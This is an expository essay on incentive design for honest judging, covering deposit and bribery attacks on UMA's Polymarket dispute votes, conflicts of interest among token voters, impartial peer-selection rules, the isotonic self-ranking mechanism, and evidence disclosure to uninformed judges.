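Deposits deter a rational attacker if he would lose at least as much as he could gain. Liu and colleagues write π for the most that a false verdict could earn, and α for the share of deposits needed to control the vote. If voters deposit W in total, the attackers must own αW of it. Losing αW outweighs the gain if αW ≥ π, so the deposits must satisfy

W ≥ π/α.

With $5 million at risk, voters must deposit about $7.7 million under UMA's 65% threshold, or $10 million under a simple majority. A higher threshold makes a false verdict more expensive to force through, but it also makes any verdict easier to block. At 65%, a group with just over 35% of the vote can block one.

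Deposits that secure several markets at once must also be checked against the combined gain from lying in all of them. Suppose a false verdict in either of two markets would earn $600,000. At a 65% threshold, each market needs about $923,000 in deposits, so a voter with $1 million could secure either one alone. The same money can't secure both, because she could gain $1.2 million by lying in both and lose only $1 million.

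The formula assumes that attackers lose their deposits, but under UMA's rules, attackers who win a majority keep theirs. The vote defines the correct answer, so the system can penalise only people who voted against the result, and when a false answer wins, those are the honest voters.

The remaining deterrent is the fear that a scandal would lower the token's price. Suppose attackers own $5 million of UMA's tokens, just enough to control the $7.7 million in deposits, and a false verdict earns them $5 million. If the price then falls by 20%, they lose $1 million and still come out $4 million ahead. Only a complete collapse would cancel their gain. Liu and colleagues add that a price fall has no fixed relation to the amount stolen in a particular market and doesn't compensate the traders who lost it. A lower price also makes the next attack cheaper, which Rahman and colleagues warn could start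 a downward spiral.

### A bribe that may cost nothing

An attacker without many tokens can try to bribe the people who have them. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a cheap way to do this that the computer scientist Andrew Miller devised. The briber promises to pay people who vote falsely, but only if the false answer loses.

Suppose voters on the winning side gain $10 each and those on the losing side forfeit $40. The briber promises $51 to anyone who votes falsely and loses. These are a voter's possible results if her own vote doesn't decide the verdict:

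| | The truth wins | The lie wins |
|---|---|---|
| She votes truthfully | gains $10 | loses $40 |
| She votes falsely, without a bribe | loses $40 | gains $10 |
| She votes falsely, with the promise | gains $11 | gains $10 |

With the promise in place, she does better by voting falsely whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, the false verdict wins and the briber pays nobody. A program can hold the money and pay it automatically, so voters don't have to trust the briber. In Buterin's name for the attack, P is the normal reward and epsilon is the small extra amount, here $1. The other $40 replaces the forfeited deposit.

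On the forum LessWrong, a reader replying to DanielVarga's 2015 post about the attack questioned whether voting falsely can be a dominant strategy, because that would suggest a unique equilibrium. The doubt is reasonable, because a split vote can also be an equilibrium. Suppose 51 of 101 voters vote truthfully and 50 falsely. The truth wins, and each false voter makes $11 but would make only $10 by switching. A truthful voter who switched would change the verdict but still earn $10, so she has no reason to switch either. With this split, the briber owes $2,550. But getting voters to split almost exactly in half is much harder than getting them all to vote the same way.

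Some obvious defences do little. Raising the forfeited deposit from $40 to $400 raises the necessary promise to $411, but a successful briber still pays nothing and only needs more money in reserve. Hiding votes until the end doesn't help if voters then reveal them, because the briber's program can read them too. A defender could make the opposite promise and offer $51 to truthful voters if the truth loses. Every voter would then earn $11 on the losing side and $10 on the winning side, so the vote would be unlikely to give a clear answer, and the defender might owe a lot of money.

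Appeals are more useful against bribery because jurors' penalties depend on the final result. A briber must have enough money to bribe the first jury and every larger panel that might hear the case on appeal. An honest party must also be able to afford the appeals.

Augur's fork counters the bribe more directly. If tokens in the false version become worthless even when that version wins, a voter who joins a false majority still loses their value. The briber would have to compensate her whether the false version won or lost, so a successful bribe would no longer be free. This protection depends on traders abandoning the false version.

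### Punishing a majority that lies

Williams and Peterson apply the same kind of punishment to judges who serve repeat customers. A betting platform pays a fee to everyone in a pool of token holders before asking them a question. Before asking the next one, it removes from the pool every token whose owner lied or failed to vote. Those tokens earn no more fees, so even a majority that forces a false verdict loses future income.

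To win with a lie, attackers must give up about half the pool of tokens. If removed tokens become worthless, the attack loses money when half the pool's value exceeds everything a false verdict could earn. Williams and Peterson calculate the fee this requires when every question has the same amount of money at risk. If x is the fee as a share of that money, n is the number of questions a year, and Y is the annual return that investors want from the tokens, the pool is worth nx/Y times the money at risk. Half of that exceeds the money at risk when x is above 2Y/n. With one question a month and a required return of 30%, the fee must be above 5%. With one question a week and a return of 25%, about 1% is enough.

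The method works only if the platform wants honest answers in future, because within a single round it gains nothing by removing liars instead of honest voters. If judges expect it to remove the wrong people, they have no reason to tell the truth. The method is also limited to facts that are common knowledge, roughly those anyone can quickly verify online. As with Augur, outside bets can make a lie too profitable for the fees to deter.

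Liu and colleagues instead leave the punishment to a trusted reviewer. Their system, like UMA, would let ordinary proposals stand unless somebody challenged them. For a challenged market, it would estimate the possible gain from a false verdict, calculate the deposits needed and announce a reward for voting. The vote would go ahead only if voters committed enough tokens. Traders would be paid as soon as the vote was decided, but the winning voters' deposits would stay locked while anyone who thought the result was wrong could put up a deposit and appeal to the reviewer.

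The reviewer could slash the false voters' deposits and use the money to compensate traders, but could not reverse the verdict. Traders therefore would not have to wait for a possible review. These reviews are like the teaching assistant's spot checks of student grades, except that people who suspect an error choose what gets checked.

Voters share the reward in proportion to their deposits, and each voter's share has to cover the cost of checking the evidence. Suppose checking costs each voter $4 and the market needs $7.7 million in deposits. If one voter can deposit $8 million, a reward of $4 is enough. If eight voters deposit $1 million each, the reward must be $32. Somebody with $1,000 would then get less than half a cent, so she would not take part. The cheapest arrangement therefore relies on a few very large holders, who may have little independent knowledge between them but have a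 lot to lose.

Liu and colleagues tested the arithmetic on 3,029 Polymarket markets that people had challenged before June 2026. They used the money in each market at the time of the challenge as the possible gain, and UMA's records for the voters' deposits. In 24 markets, the required deposits exceeded everything the available voters had, so the system could not have secured them. The researchers would send such markets straight to the reviewer. For the others, they simulated three average costs of checking:

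| Average cost of checking | What it represents | Reward sufficient for 99% of the remaining markets |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | A search with help from AI | About $20 |
| $1 | Five minutes of a person's time | About $120 |
| $4 | Twenty minutes of a person's time | About $480 |

One forfeited $750 deposit would cover any of these rewards. The figures treat each market separately and leave out what voters lose by having their tokens locked up. They also count only the money in the Polymarket market, so a voter with a large bet elsewhere could still gain from lying.

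In the model, everyone who votes has done the checking. That assumption may be reasonable where the deposits are large. A voter who skips the work saves $4 but puts perhaps $1 million at risk, so even a one-in-100,000 chance of losing it would cost her $10 on average. But this depends on somebody appealing every false verdict and on the reviewer always ruling correctly. A corrupt reviewer could slash honest voters' deposits, and an unreliable one would weaken the threat of slashing that the system relies on to keep voters honest.

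Liu and colleagues also assume that each question has a clear correct answer that voters can find. They give the example of a bet on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin by a deadline. The company sold in time, but the public learned of the sale after the deadline. A reviewer would have to decide whether such a sale counted before saying that anyone had voted falsely.

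## How have token votes worked when the voters had bets?

In *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Osipovich and Kessler (2026) noted that nothing stops UMA's token holders, who judge disputed Polymarket bets, from voting on bets in which they have a personal stake. Most of the voters are anonymous, but their votes and trades are recorded on public blockchains, so reporters and researchers can compare the two.

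### How often a bet reaches a vote

Traders dispute very few Polymarket bets. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identified 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those settled through UMA. By September 2026, their records contained 4,334 challenges against about 2.12 million proposed outcomes, or roughly one in 490. On Polymarket, a first challenge usually leads to a new proposal, and only a second sends the question to the token holders.

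The number of disputes has grown quickly. In the Barron's article *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, Devor (2026) counted 354 UMA votes on Polymarket bets in March 2026, more than triple the number a year earlier. Bloomberg counted nearly 2,000 disputed contracts over the previous year, including 230 in April 2026, up from 79 six months before, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. The monthly figures may differ because the same bet can go to a vote more than once. Polymarket was also growing fast, so the increase doesn't mean that any particular bet had become more likely to end in a dispute.

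Polymarket reports that 0.21% of its markets triggered a vote over 12 months. This figure counts every market equally, including many bets on football scores and the price of bitcoin, where anybody can look up the answer. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, sorted 558 disputed markets by topic and found that 20% were political. In Jia and colleagues' data, politics accounts for less than 7% of the markets in the five largest topics. The comparison is rough because the two groups classified topics differently, but it suggests that political bets end in disputes about three times as often as their share of markets would predict.

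The 230 contracts in April had a combined trading volume of more than $1 billion, an average of over $4 million each. Volume overstates the amount at stake in a verdict, because a share traded ten times is counted ten times.

Many of the votes are also about timing rather than what happened. Liu and colleagues found that 54% of votes ended in a ruling of "too early", 25% in "yes", 19% in "no" and 2% in "unknown".

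### A few wallets with half the votes

According to Bloomberg's count, nine wallets cast about half of all UMA votes on Polymarket bets over three years. An outcome needs 65% of the vote to win, so a group with half the vote can block any outcome by itself and can force one through with 30% of the remaining votes.

DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes Bloomberg's finding that the nine "have essentially always voted together and for the winning position". This may be collusion, but honest voters would also agree nearly all the time if most questions were as simple as whether a football match had finished. A group that casts half the votes will also rarely lose, whether or not it is right.

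Smaller voters lose tokens if they vote against the result, so they have a reason to follow the group. DeFi Rate quotes a trader who complained that disputes often become a matter of "predicting where the largest voting blocs will land". Output agreement has the same weakness, but here everyone also knows whose answer they have to match.

The tokens are also cheap. Devor reported in May 2026 that UMA traded at about $0.51, down 98% from its peak in February 2021, and that all the tokens were worth roughly $46 million. An attacker needs far less than that to control a vote, because only tokens used to vote count. The low price also leaves voters with less to lose from a scandal.

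### Votes that match bets

Barron's randomly sampled 50 Polymarket bets that UMA had settled over a recent four-month period. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the market, and in every case the vote matched the bet.

The *Wall Street Journal* found far fewer conflicts. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, the newspaper linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, but found a voter with a direct financial stake in only about one in five disputes. It also found that the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power in most disputes.

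The gap between 72% and about 20% is too large to be sampling error. With a random sample of 50, the 95% confidence interval around Barron's figure runs from about 58% to 83%. The newspapers may have matched voters to trading accounts differently, set different minimum bet sizes, or looked at different periods. Until somebody reconciles the methods, the safest conclusion is that conflicts of interest are common but their exact rate is unknown. Both figures could also be too low, since a voter can bet through an account that nobody has linked to her.

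One voter, who calls himself Scout, told the *Journal* that he routinely bets on disputes he helps to settle, and he defended the practice, according to a summary on Webull. An older analysis by DL News found that prominent members of a private chat group for Polymarket traders had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and rarely lost money on them. One member, among the ten biggest winners in seven such markets, denied wrongdoing and said that members regularly disagreed about outcomes.

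Polymarket's rules let trading continue during a dispute, so a large token holder can wait for a dispute, buy shares in the outcome she intends to vote for, and then vote. Freeman and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to choose judges only after trading had closed. Jia and colleagues found trades within 24 hours of the first challenge in 2,347 Polymarket markets. The first trade typically came within an hour of the challenge, and trading peaked after about seven hours.

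### Telling a biased vote from an honest one

A vote that matches a bet may be honest, because somebody who believes that an event happened has good reason to buy "yes" shares and then vote "yes". Barron's found two voters with bets on "no" in a market about a call between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Both voted "no", which was also the final verdict, but nobody can tell from their votes alone whether they believed it.

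Still, not one vote in the sample went against the voter's bet, which is striking. People often bet before an event and turn out to be wrong, and an honest voter in that position should vote against her own bet. If one betting voter in ten had bet wrongly and voted honestly, the chance of finding no vote against a bet would be about 2%, even with only one betting voter in each of the 36 disputes.

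This has an innocent explanation too. A trader who paid $0.60 for "yes" shares and then learned that the event hadn't happened could sell them for whatever they were still worth, and perhaps buy "no" shares instead. By the time of the vote, her bet would match her honest opinion. Barron's counted bets that were active during the dispute, so it would have missed people who had changed their minds and sold.

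The full trading history would help to separate the two explanations. The most useful voters to study are those who bought shares before the disputed evidence appeared and did not trade again. On a purely factual question, such as whether two governments had signed an agreement by a certain date, an old bet should have little effect on how an honest person reads the new evidence. If early buyers on both sides of the same question mostly voted for the outcome they had bet on, that would suggest the money had influenced them. The test works less well for ambiguous questions, because people may have chosen their bets based on how they read the rules.

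Researchers could also ask people with no bets and no tokens to judge the same disputes without seeing the verdicts. If voters with bets disagreed with this panel more often than other voters did, and mostly in the direction that made them money, that would be fairly strong evidence of bias. An experiment could also give voters small "yes" or "no" positions at random. Any difference between the groups' votes would then have to come from the positions.

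Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Barron's that the potential conflicts were too small to matter and that the votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". If so, traders in those 36 markets would have been paid the same without the conflicted votes. But his answer covers only the bets that Barron's could find, and not the influence a voter can have by announcing her position. Polymarket replied that slashing discourages people from voting against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. That is true for a voter who expects the others to be honest, but if she expects a false answer to win, slashing gives her another reason to vote for it.

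### A deal that had not happened

In March 2025, a Polymarket bet asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed when somebody proposed settling the market as "yes", and another user challenged the proposal. The price of a "yes" share still rose from $0.09 to $1 between 24 and 25 March, and the token vote settled the market as "yes".

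*A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) attributed the result to a user who had accumulated more than 1.3 million UMA tokens and become one of the largest holders. The market had about $7 million in trading volume, but its biggest winner gained only around $55,000. Deposits are meant to deter attackers who are after a profit, but here the system failed on a question with a clear answer and nobody seems to have made much money from the failure.

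Liu and colleagues treat this as a security failure because public evidence showed that "yes" was wrong. Their proposed reviewer could have pointed to the missing agreement and slashed the deposits of everyone who had voted "yes".

### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

Far more money went into a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. On 24 June he appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* put the market's volume at $242 million and noted that outlets including the BBC, Reuters and the *New York Times* had described the outfit as a suit or "suit-style". Others said it wasn't a suit because he wore no tie or because the pieces did not match. Users proposed and challenged both answers, and in July the token holders ruled "no".

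Traders accused the voters of manipulation. Lambur denied this, saying "There is no evidence of manipulation of UMA", according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. The accusation is hard to prove or disprove, because a voter with a large bet on "no" could have sincerely thought that the outfit was not a suit, or talked herself into thinking so. Ambiguous wording lets a judge favour her own bet without saying anything clearly false.

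The bet on Strategy's bitcoin raised a different wording problem, because the company sold bitcoin in May 2026 but announced the sale only after the deadline. The answer was "yes" if the bet was about what the company did, but there was a case for "no" if it was about what the public could confirm in time. The Defiant called this $85 million dispute the largest live test of UMA's voting since the suit market.

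The verdict was "no", and in July 2026 traders sued Polymarket over it. DeFi Rate reported that one trader blamed a change to the rules for a $500,000 loss. Osipovich and Kessler quote Polymarket's terms of use, under which the company "is not responsible for any disputes related to the resolution of any Contracts".

Liu and colleagues' security guarantee does not cover the suit and Strategy markets, because it assumes a single correct answer. They recommend resolving ambiguity before the vote by naming the data source, fixing the cutoff time and spelling out the awkward cases. The Strategy dispute might not have arisen if the market's rules had specified whether an unannounced sale counted.

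### When the platform steps in

The Trump–Xi market shows how much influence Polymarket can have over a vote it doesn't formally control. About $12 million in bets depended on whether the two men would talk in March 2026. When reporters asked Trump if he had spoken to Xi about the war with Iran, he answered, "I have." But Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one.

On the evening of 29 March, the price implied up to a 96.5% chance that the call had happened. Devor found no news to explain the rise, which seems to have begun when somebody with about 10% of the UMA vote announced on the chat platform Discord that he was voting "yes". UMA's hidden voting offers no protection against an announcement like this.

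Polymarket then published a clarification saying there was no consensus of credible reporting that the conversation had taken place. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market closed as "no". The voters may have switched because the clarification settled what the rules meant, or because they now expected everyone else to vote "no". Either way, Polymarket had more effect on the verdict than any ordinary token holder.

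The intervention may well have improved the answer, but it makes the system hard to describe as a vote by independent judges. It also moves the conflict of interest to the people who write clarifications. A clarification can shift millions of dollars between traders, so people have to trust that nobody who writes one has a bet or knows somebody who does. In another case, Polymarket said that UMA had got the answer wrong and used its own money to refund traders.

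Polymarket's competitor Kalshi makes the final decision on all its markets and says it tries to prevent disputes through careful wording. Polymarket's newer platform for American users doesn't use UMA either, but most of the company's trading is on its international platform, which does. According to Outlook Money, Polymarket said it was working to make its resolution process more transparent and reliable. One trader complained that earlier promises of improvement had led to no meaningful change. Liu and colleagues, who consulted UMA's voting records in August 2026, still describe a UMA vote as the way Polymarket settles challenged outcomes.

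### Checking the verdicts with language models

An AI model with no tokens and no bets could provide a second opinion. Wen and colleagues gave five models the rules of 259 disputed markets that had since closed, let them search the web, and asked for the correct outcome. Each model answered three times, and the researchers compared its majority answer with the final result:

| Model | Agreement with the final result | Same answer all three times |
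|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

These percentages measure agreement with the official result, not accuracy. A model that correctly said Ukraine had not agreed to a mineral deal would have scored lower for it. Wen and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign that models could help settle disputes, but agreement would also be high if models and voters made the same mistakes.

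The models may have had an unfair advantage. The researchers relied on the prompt to restrict them to information from before the final decision. A web search could easily have returned an article with the verdict, and a model might have used it despite the instruction.

The 259 results also may not all have come from token votes. The researchers included any market with at least one challenge and a final outcome. A first challenge on Polymarket usually leads to a new proposal, so some of these markets may have closed without a vote because nobody challenged the second proposal. Those would probably be easier cases than the ones that went to a vote.

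The most informative markets are the 27 where DeepSeek disagreed with the official result. Independent reviewers could judge whether the model was wrong, the voters were wrong, or the question had two reasonable answers. If voters with bets were on the winning side in most of the markets where the official answer was wrong, that would be much better evidence about bias than an overall agreement rate of 90%.

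Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules. They gave four models the rules of 549 markets that later ended in disputes and 549 that did not. Guessing would have been right half the time. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was right 57% of the time, and GPT-4o 40%. The researchers conclude that the wording of the rules has little to do with whether a dispute arises, and that unclear or late evidence matters more. But the models may have missed ambiguities in the rules, since a word like "suit" can seem clear until someone wears an outfit that might or might not be one.

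## Can the rules keep a judge's report from affecting the judge's own prospects?

The shareholder in the ten-judge market gains by lying because her answer changes the value of her own shares. The organiser could pay her enough to outweigh that gain, or he could ask her to settle a market in which she owns nothing. If trading is anonymous, he can't tell which markets those are. But when researchers compete for grants, the organiser knows who submitted each application, so he can let applicants judge one another under rules that stop a report from affecting its writer's own chances.

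Moulin's *Impartial Peer Evaluation* explains that organisers rely on competitors because often only other experts know enough to judge specialised work. Confidentiality does not remove the conflict of interest, because an evaluator still knows that her report on a rival can affect her own standing.

In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, Holzman and Moulin (2013) call a rule for awarding a prize *impartial* if nobody's message can affect whether she wins it herself. They assume that people care only about whether they themselves win, so an impartial rule gives them no reason to lie. *Impartial selection* means using such a rule to choose winners from within a group.

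### What an impartial rule must give up

Giving the prize to whoever has the most nominations is not impartial. If Ana and Ben are tied, Ana can win by withdrawing her nomination of Ben.

Any impartial rule that leaves nothing to chance can go badly wrong. Suppose Ana and Ben nominate each other, nobody else has a nomination, and the rule picks Ana. If Ben withdraws his nomination of Ana, he still loses, because under an impartial rule his own nomination can't affect whether he wins. Ben now has the only nomination, but the prize goes to somebody else.

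*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) proves that extra prizes do not solve this, as long as the number of prizes is fixed and somebody has to lose. Suppose there are three people and two prizes, and Cara loses when nobody nominates anybody. Let Ana and Ben each choose whether to nominate Cara, which gives four cases. Cara must win in the three cases where she has a nomination, because otherwise both prizes would go to people with no nominations. Ana's choice can't affect whether she wins, so she wins in an even number of the four cases, and so does Ben. Adding Cara's three wins to these two even numbers gives an odd total, but two prizes in each of four cases makes eight, so no such rule exists.

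Holzman and Moulin studied groups in which everyone must nominate exactly one other person. According to *Impartial nomination correspondences* (Tamura and Ohseto, 2014), Holzman and Moulin showed that no impartial rule can guarantee both that a unanimous choice wins and that somebody with no nominations loses. They also showed that an impartial rule that ignores who cast each ballot must choose the same person every time. Tamura and Ohseto's solution can give the prize to more than one person. A survey by Olckers and Walsh likewise concludes that being able to vary the number of prizes is crucial.

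### Splitting the group at random

With a fixed number of prizes, the organiser can use chance instead. Suppose six researchers compete for two grants and make these nominations:

| Candidate | Nominated by |
|---|---|
| Ana | Cara, Dev, Eli, Fay |
| Ben | Ana, Cara, Dev |
| Cara | Ben, Eli |
| Dev | Fay |
| Eli | nobody |
| Fay | nobody |

Ana and Ben would win under a simple count, with seven nominations between them. But Ben leads Cara by only one nomination, so he has a reason not to nominate her.

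Alon and colleagues' *partition rule* splits the group in half at random and ignores nominations within each half. Each half then chooses a winner from the other. Suppose Ana, Ben and Eli form one half. The other half gives Ana three nominations and Ben two, so Ana wins. Ben and Eli both nominate Cara, so she wins in her half. Nominating Cara can't hurt Ben's chances, because he is competing only with Ana and Eli.

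He loses to Cara despite having more nominations, because the split put him in the same half as Ana. Across all ten ways of splitting the group into threes, with ties broken at random, the winners' combined nominations average about 6.1.

Alon and colleagues prove that, whoever nominates whom, splitting the candidates randomly into two groups gives the winners, on average, at least a quarter of the largest possible total of nominations. With more prizes, the organiser can use more groups and let everyone outside a group judge the people in it. For 1,000 prizes he would use about ten groups, so each candidate would lose only about a tenth of her nominations. The guaranteed share approaches 100% as the number of prizes grows.

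The guarantee is weakest for a single prize. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) analyses a version in which a coin toss makes each person either a voter or a candidate. The most popular person is a candidate half the time, and on average half of her supporters are voters, so the guarantee is a quarter. The rule does no better than that when there is only one nomination in the whole group, but the guarantee rises to about 44% when the most popular person has ten nominations.

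No impartial rule can guarantee that the winner has, on average, more than half as many nominations as the most nominated person. When Ana and Ben have only each other's nominations, at least one of them, say Ana, wins no more than half the time. If Ana withdraws her nomination of Ben, impartiality keeps her chance of winning the same, but she is now the only person with a nomination. Fischer and Klimm reach this limit with a rule that goes through the group in random order, counting more people's nominations as fewer candidates remain. If nobody may abstain, their rule guarantees at least 7/12, and no impartial rule can guarantee more than 3/4.

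These limits come from contests with very few nominations. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (Bousquet, Norin and Vetta, 2014) proves that an impartial rule can choose a winner whose votes average as close to 100% of the most popular person's as the organiser likes, provided that person has enough votes. Impartiality therefore lowers this percentage much more in a small committee than in a large electorate.

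### Applicants who review their rivals

Some funders and observatories already make applicants review one another. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) traces the idea to a 2009 proposal by Merrifield and Saari for allocating telescope time.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) piloted their scheme in 2013. NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals* describes groups of 25 to 40 proposals, in which each applicant reviewed and ranked seven. Applicants declared conflicts of interest, did not know who was reviewing their proposals, and were disqualified if they missed the 30-day deadline.

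Applicants in the pilot reviewed proposals that competed with their own, so the pilot was not impartial. NSF tried to offset this with a bonus. An applicant would move up about two places if her ranking matched the group's exactly, and would get nothing if she reversed it. Suppose an applicant who would otherwise match the group exactly swaps the best and worst of the seven proposals she reviews. This halves her bonus, which loses her about one place. She gains at most one place by pushing the best proposal below her own, and she may also lift the worst proposal above her own.

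The bonus is a form of output agreement, and NSF told applicants to rank proposals as they expected the group to, rather than by their own preference. An applicant who saw merit in an unusual idea would therefore lose by saying so, even though NSF did not want to discourage innovative proposals. Fischer and Klimm call it debatable whether the scheme gives the right incentives.

The largest test in astronomy is at ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, which replaced most of its expert panels in 2021 (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026, *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*). Each applicant team now names a reviewer, who ranks ten proposals without knowing who wrote them. If the reviewer doesn't finish, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal. In 2025, 1,106 reviewers ranked 1,595 proposals.

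ALMA's design isn't impartial either, but a reviewer has little to gain by lying. If she pushes a rival below her own proposal, she moves up one place out of roughly 1,600. She also has to rank all ten proposals she reviews from best to worst, so she can't mark one down without moving another up.

Carpenter and Corvillón compared the new system with eight earlier rounds of panel review. Under the new system, the ranks that reviewers gave the same proposal typically varied by 2.63 places, and about 26% of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank. When the researchers simulated the same process using the panel members' independent scores, the ranks varied by 2.59 places, and this fell to 2.40 after the panels had met to discuss the proposals. Reviewers under the new system disagreed a great deal, but the panel members had disagreed almost as much before they met.

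If many reviewers had sabotaged strong rivals, the best proposals' ranks should have varied more than they did under the panels, but the spread looks similar under both systems. This is weak evidence against sabotage, because occasional sabotage would hardly change the averages. ALMA also began hiding applicants' identities at about the same time, so Carpenter and Corvillón treat the comparison as descriptive.

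### Asking authors to rank their own papers

Weijie Su, a statistician, takes the opposite approach and asks the people with the largest stake. Authors usually know which of their papers is best, but if a conference asked them to score their own work, they could exaggerate. Su (2021), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, proposes asking only for a ranking. Under his *isotonic mechanism*, an author who submits several papers ranks them from best to worst before seeing any reviews. The conference then changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible to fit her order. If the papers' scores are y₁ to yₙ, the adjusted scores r₁ to rₙ are the numbers that minimise

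(y₁ − r₁)² + … + (yₙ − rₙ)²,

subject to the condition that no paper scores lower than one the author ranked below it.

Suppose an author's four papers receive scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3. If she ranks them in that order, the scores don't change. If she swaps the middle two, the 7 and the 4 contradict her ranking, so both become their average, 5.5. She can move points between her papers by changing the ranking, but she can't raise their total.

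Su proves that an honest ranking maximises the author's expected benefit under three conditions. The author must know the true order, the reviewers' errors must follow the same pattern for every paper, and the author's benefit must be a sum of U(r) over her papers, where U never decreases and is *convex*, meaning that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. Su defends the convexity assumption by noting that the highest scores can earn a paper a talk instead of a poster.

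The proof adds up the scores from the top of the author's ranking. For any given set of review errors, the true order makes each running total at least as high as a false order would, and this still holds after the scores are adjusted. When two sets of scores have the same overall total, the sum of U over the scores is at least as large for the set with the higher running totals, for any convex U.

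In the example, suppose the reviewers' order is correct and the author values only points above 5. She gets 3 + 2 = 5 if she reports honestly and 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4 if she swaps the middle papers. But if the conference accepts every paper that scores at least 5 and she cares only about the number accepted, she does better by swapping, which gets three papers accepted instead of two. An acceptance threshold violates the convexity condition because the point that brings a paper up to the threshold is worth far more to her than the next one.

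Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*. They collected rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 papers, and promised that the rankings would not affect decisions. For each paper, they picked one review score at random, adjusted it using the rankings, and compared the result with the average of the other reviews. The adjustment reduced the squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

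Some of that improvement would probably occur even if the authors knew nothing about the quality of their papers. Suppose two papers are equally good and their author ranks them by tossing a coin. Half the time her ranking contradicts the scores and the mechanism averages the two scores, which halves the expected squared error. Overall, the random ranking reduces the expected squared error by a quarter.

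The rankings contained real information, though not much about the scores. Authors' favourite papers scored 4.80 on average and their least favourite 4.50, and for 42% of authors the least favourite scored at least as well as the favourite. The difference in citations was larger. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that authors' top-ranked papers received twice as many citations over 16 months as their bottom-ranked ones.

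An experiment without consequences can't show whether authors would stay honest when their rankings count. Only 59% said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it counted. ICML 2026 was the first to use the rankings. If the adjusted score differs greatly from the original, the conference alerts the official handling the paper, who can look again or recruit another reviewer. The alert doesn't reveal whether the author thought the score too high or too low.

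Su and Su cite the honesty theorem to support this policy, but the theorem covers authors who benefit directly from the adjusted scores. An author who only wants a second look at one paper has different incentives. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that flagging papers creates "weaker and less predictable incentives" than using the scores for acceptance. In May 2026 they said that a randomised experiment was under way at the conference and that they expected to report findings later that year.

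### Favours, friends and careless reviews

Impartial rules let judges be honest about rivals without hurting their own chances, but also let them do rivals favours. Under the partition rule, for example, two friends in different halves can safely nominate each other. Alon and colleagues prove that preventing this would destroy nearly all the benefit of voting. With 100 candidates and five prizes, a rule under which no pair can both gain by lying can guarantee at most 5.05% of the largest possible total of nominations, compared with 5% for drawing the winners by lottery.

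Conferences try to make favours harder to arrange. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), which models collusion between strangers, reviews two safeguards. One limits the probability of assigning any particular reviewer to any particular paper, which makes the matches 5% to 15% worse. The other forbids two authors from reviewing each other, but three authors can still trade favours in a circle.

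A judge may also care who wins if she herself does not win. Alon and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if people get some satisfaction from the success of those they honestly support. It does not cover someone who wants a relative to win regardless of merit, as many of the Indian business owners apparently did when their rankings could affect a grant. The isotonic mechanism has a similar weakness, because a professor may rank a student's paper too high to help the student find a job.

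Finally, a reviewer whose report can't affect her own prospects has nothing to gain by taking care over it. ALMA's threat of rejection makes people submit reviews, but not necessarily good ones. When Carpenter and Corvillón had reviewers assess one another's comments, the reviewers rated 10% as low quality. At that rate, a team that receives ten reviews has about a 65% chance of getting at least one bad one.

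Fischer and Klimm suggest combining impartial selection with peer prediction, so that careful reviewers get a larger reward. The reward would have to be money, or something else outside the contest. A bonus that improves a reviewer's ranking, like NSF's, would let her report affect her own result again.

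## When do opposing parties reveal the truth to an uninformed judge?

The people with a stake in a verdict often know the most about the case. An organiser can let them present evidence and arguments to a judge who gains nothing from the verdict, as a court does, instead of trying to make them honest judges. This judge knows less than the parties, who may withhold anything that hurts their case.

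### What a judge can learn from silence

Suppose a builder sues a homeowner for payment. An engineer has graded the work from 0 to 4, with every grade equally likely, and the judge wants to award $1,000 per point. The builder has the engineer's report, which he can show or withhold but can't forge.

If the judge sees no report, she might assume an average grade and award $2,000. Builders with a 3 or a 4 would then show their reports, and the rest would have no reason to. But the grades of those who stay silent average 1, so a judge who works this out will award them $1,000. A builder with a 2 now does better by showing his report. That lowers the average for those still silent to 0.5, so a builder with a 1 shows his too. Only a builder with a 0 has nothing to gain from showing his report, and a judge who awards nothing for silence is always right.

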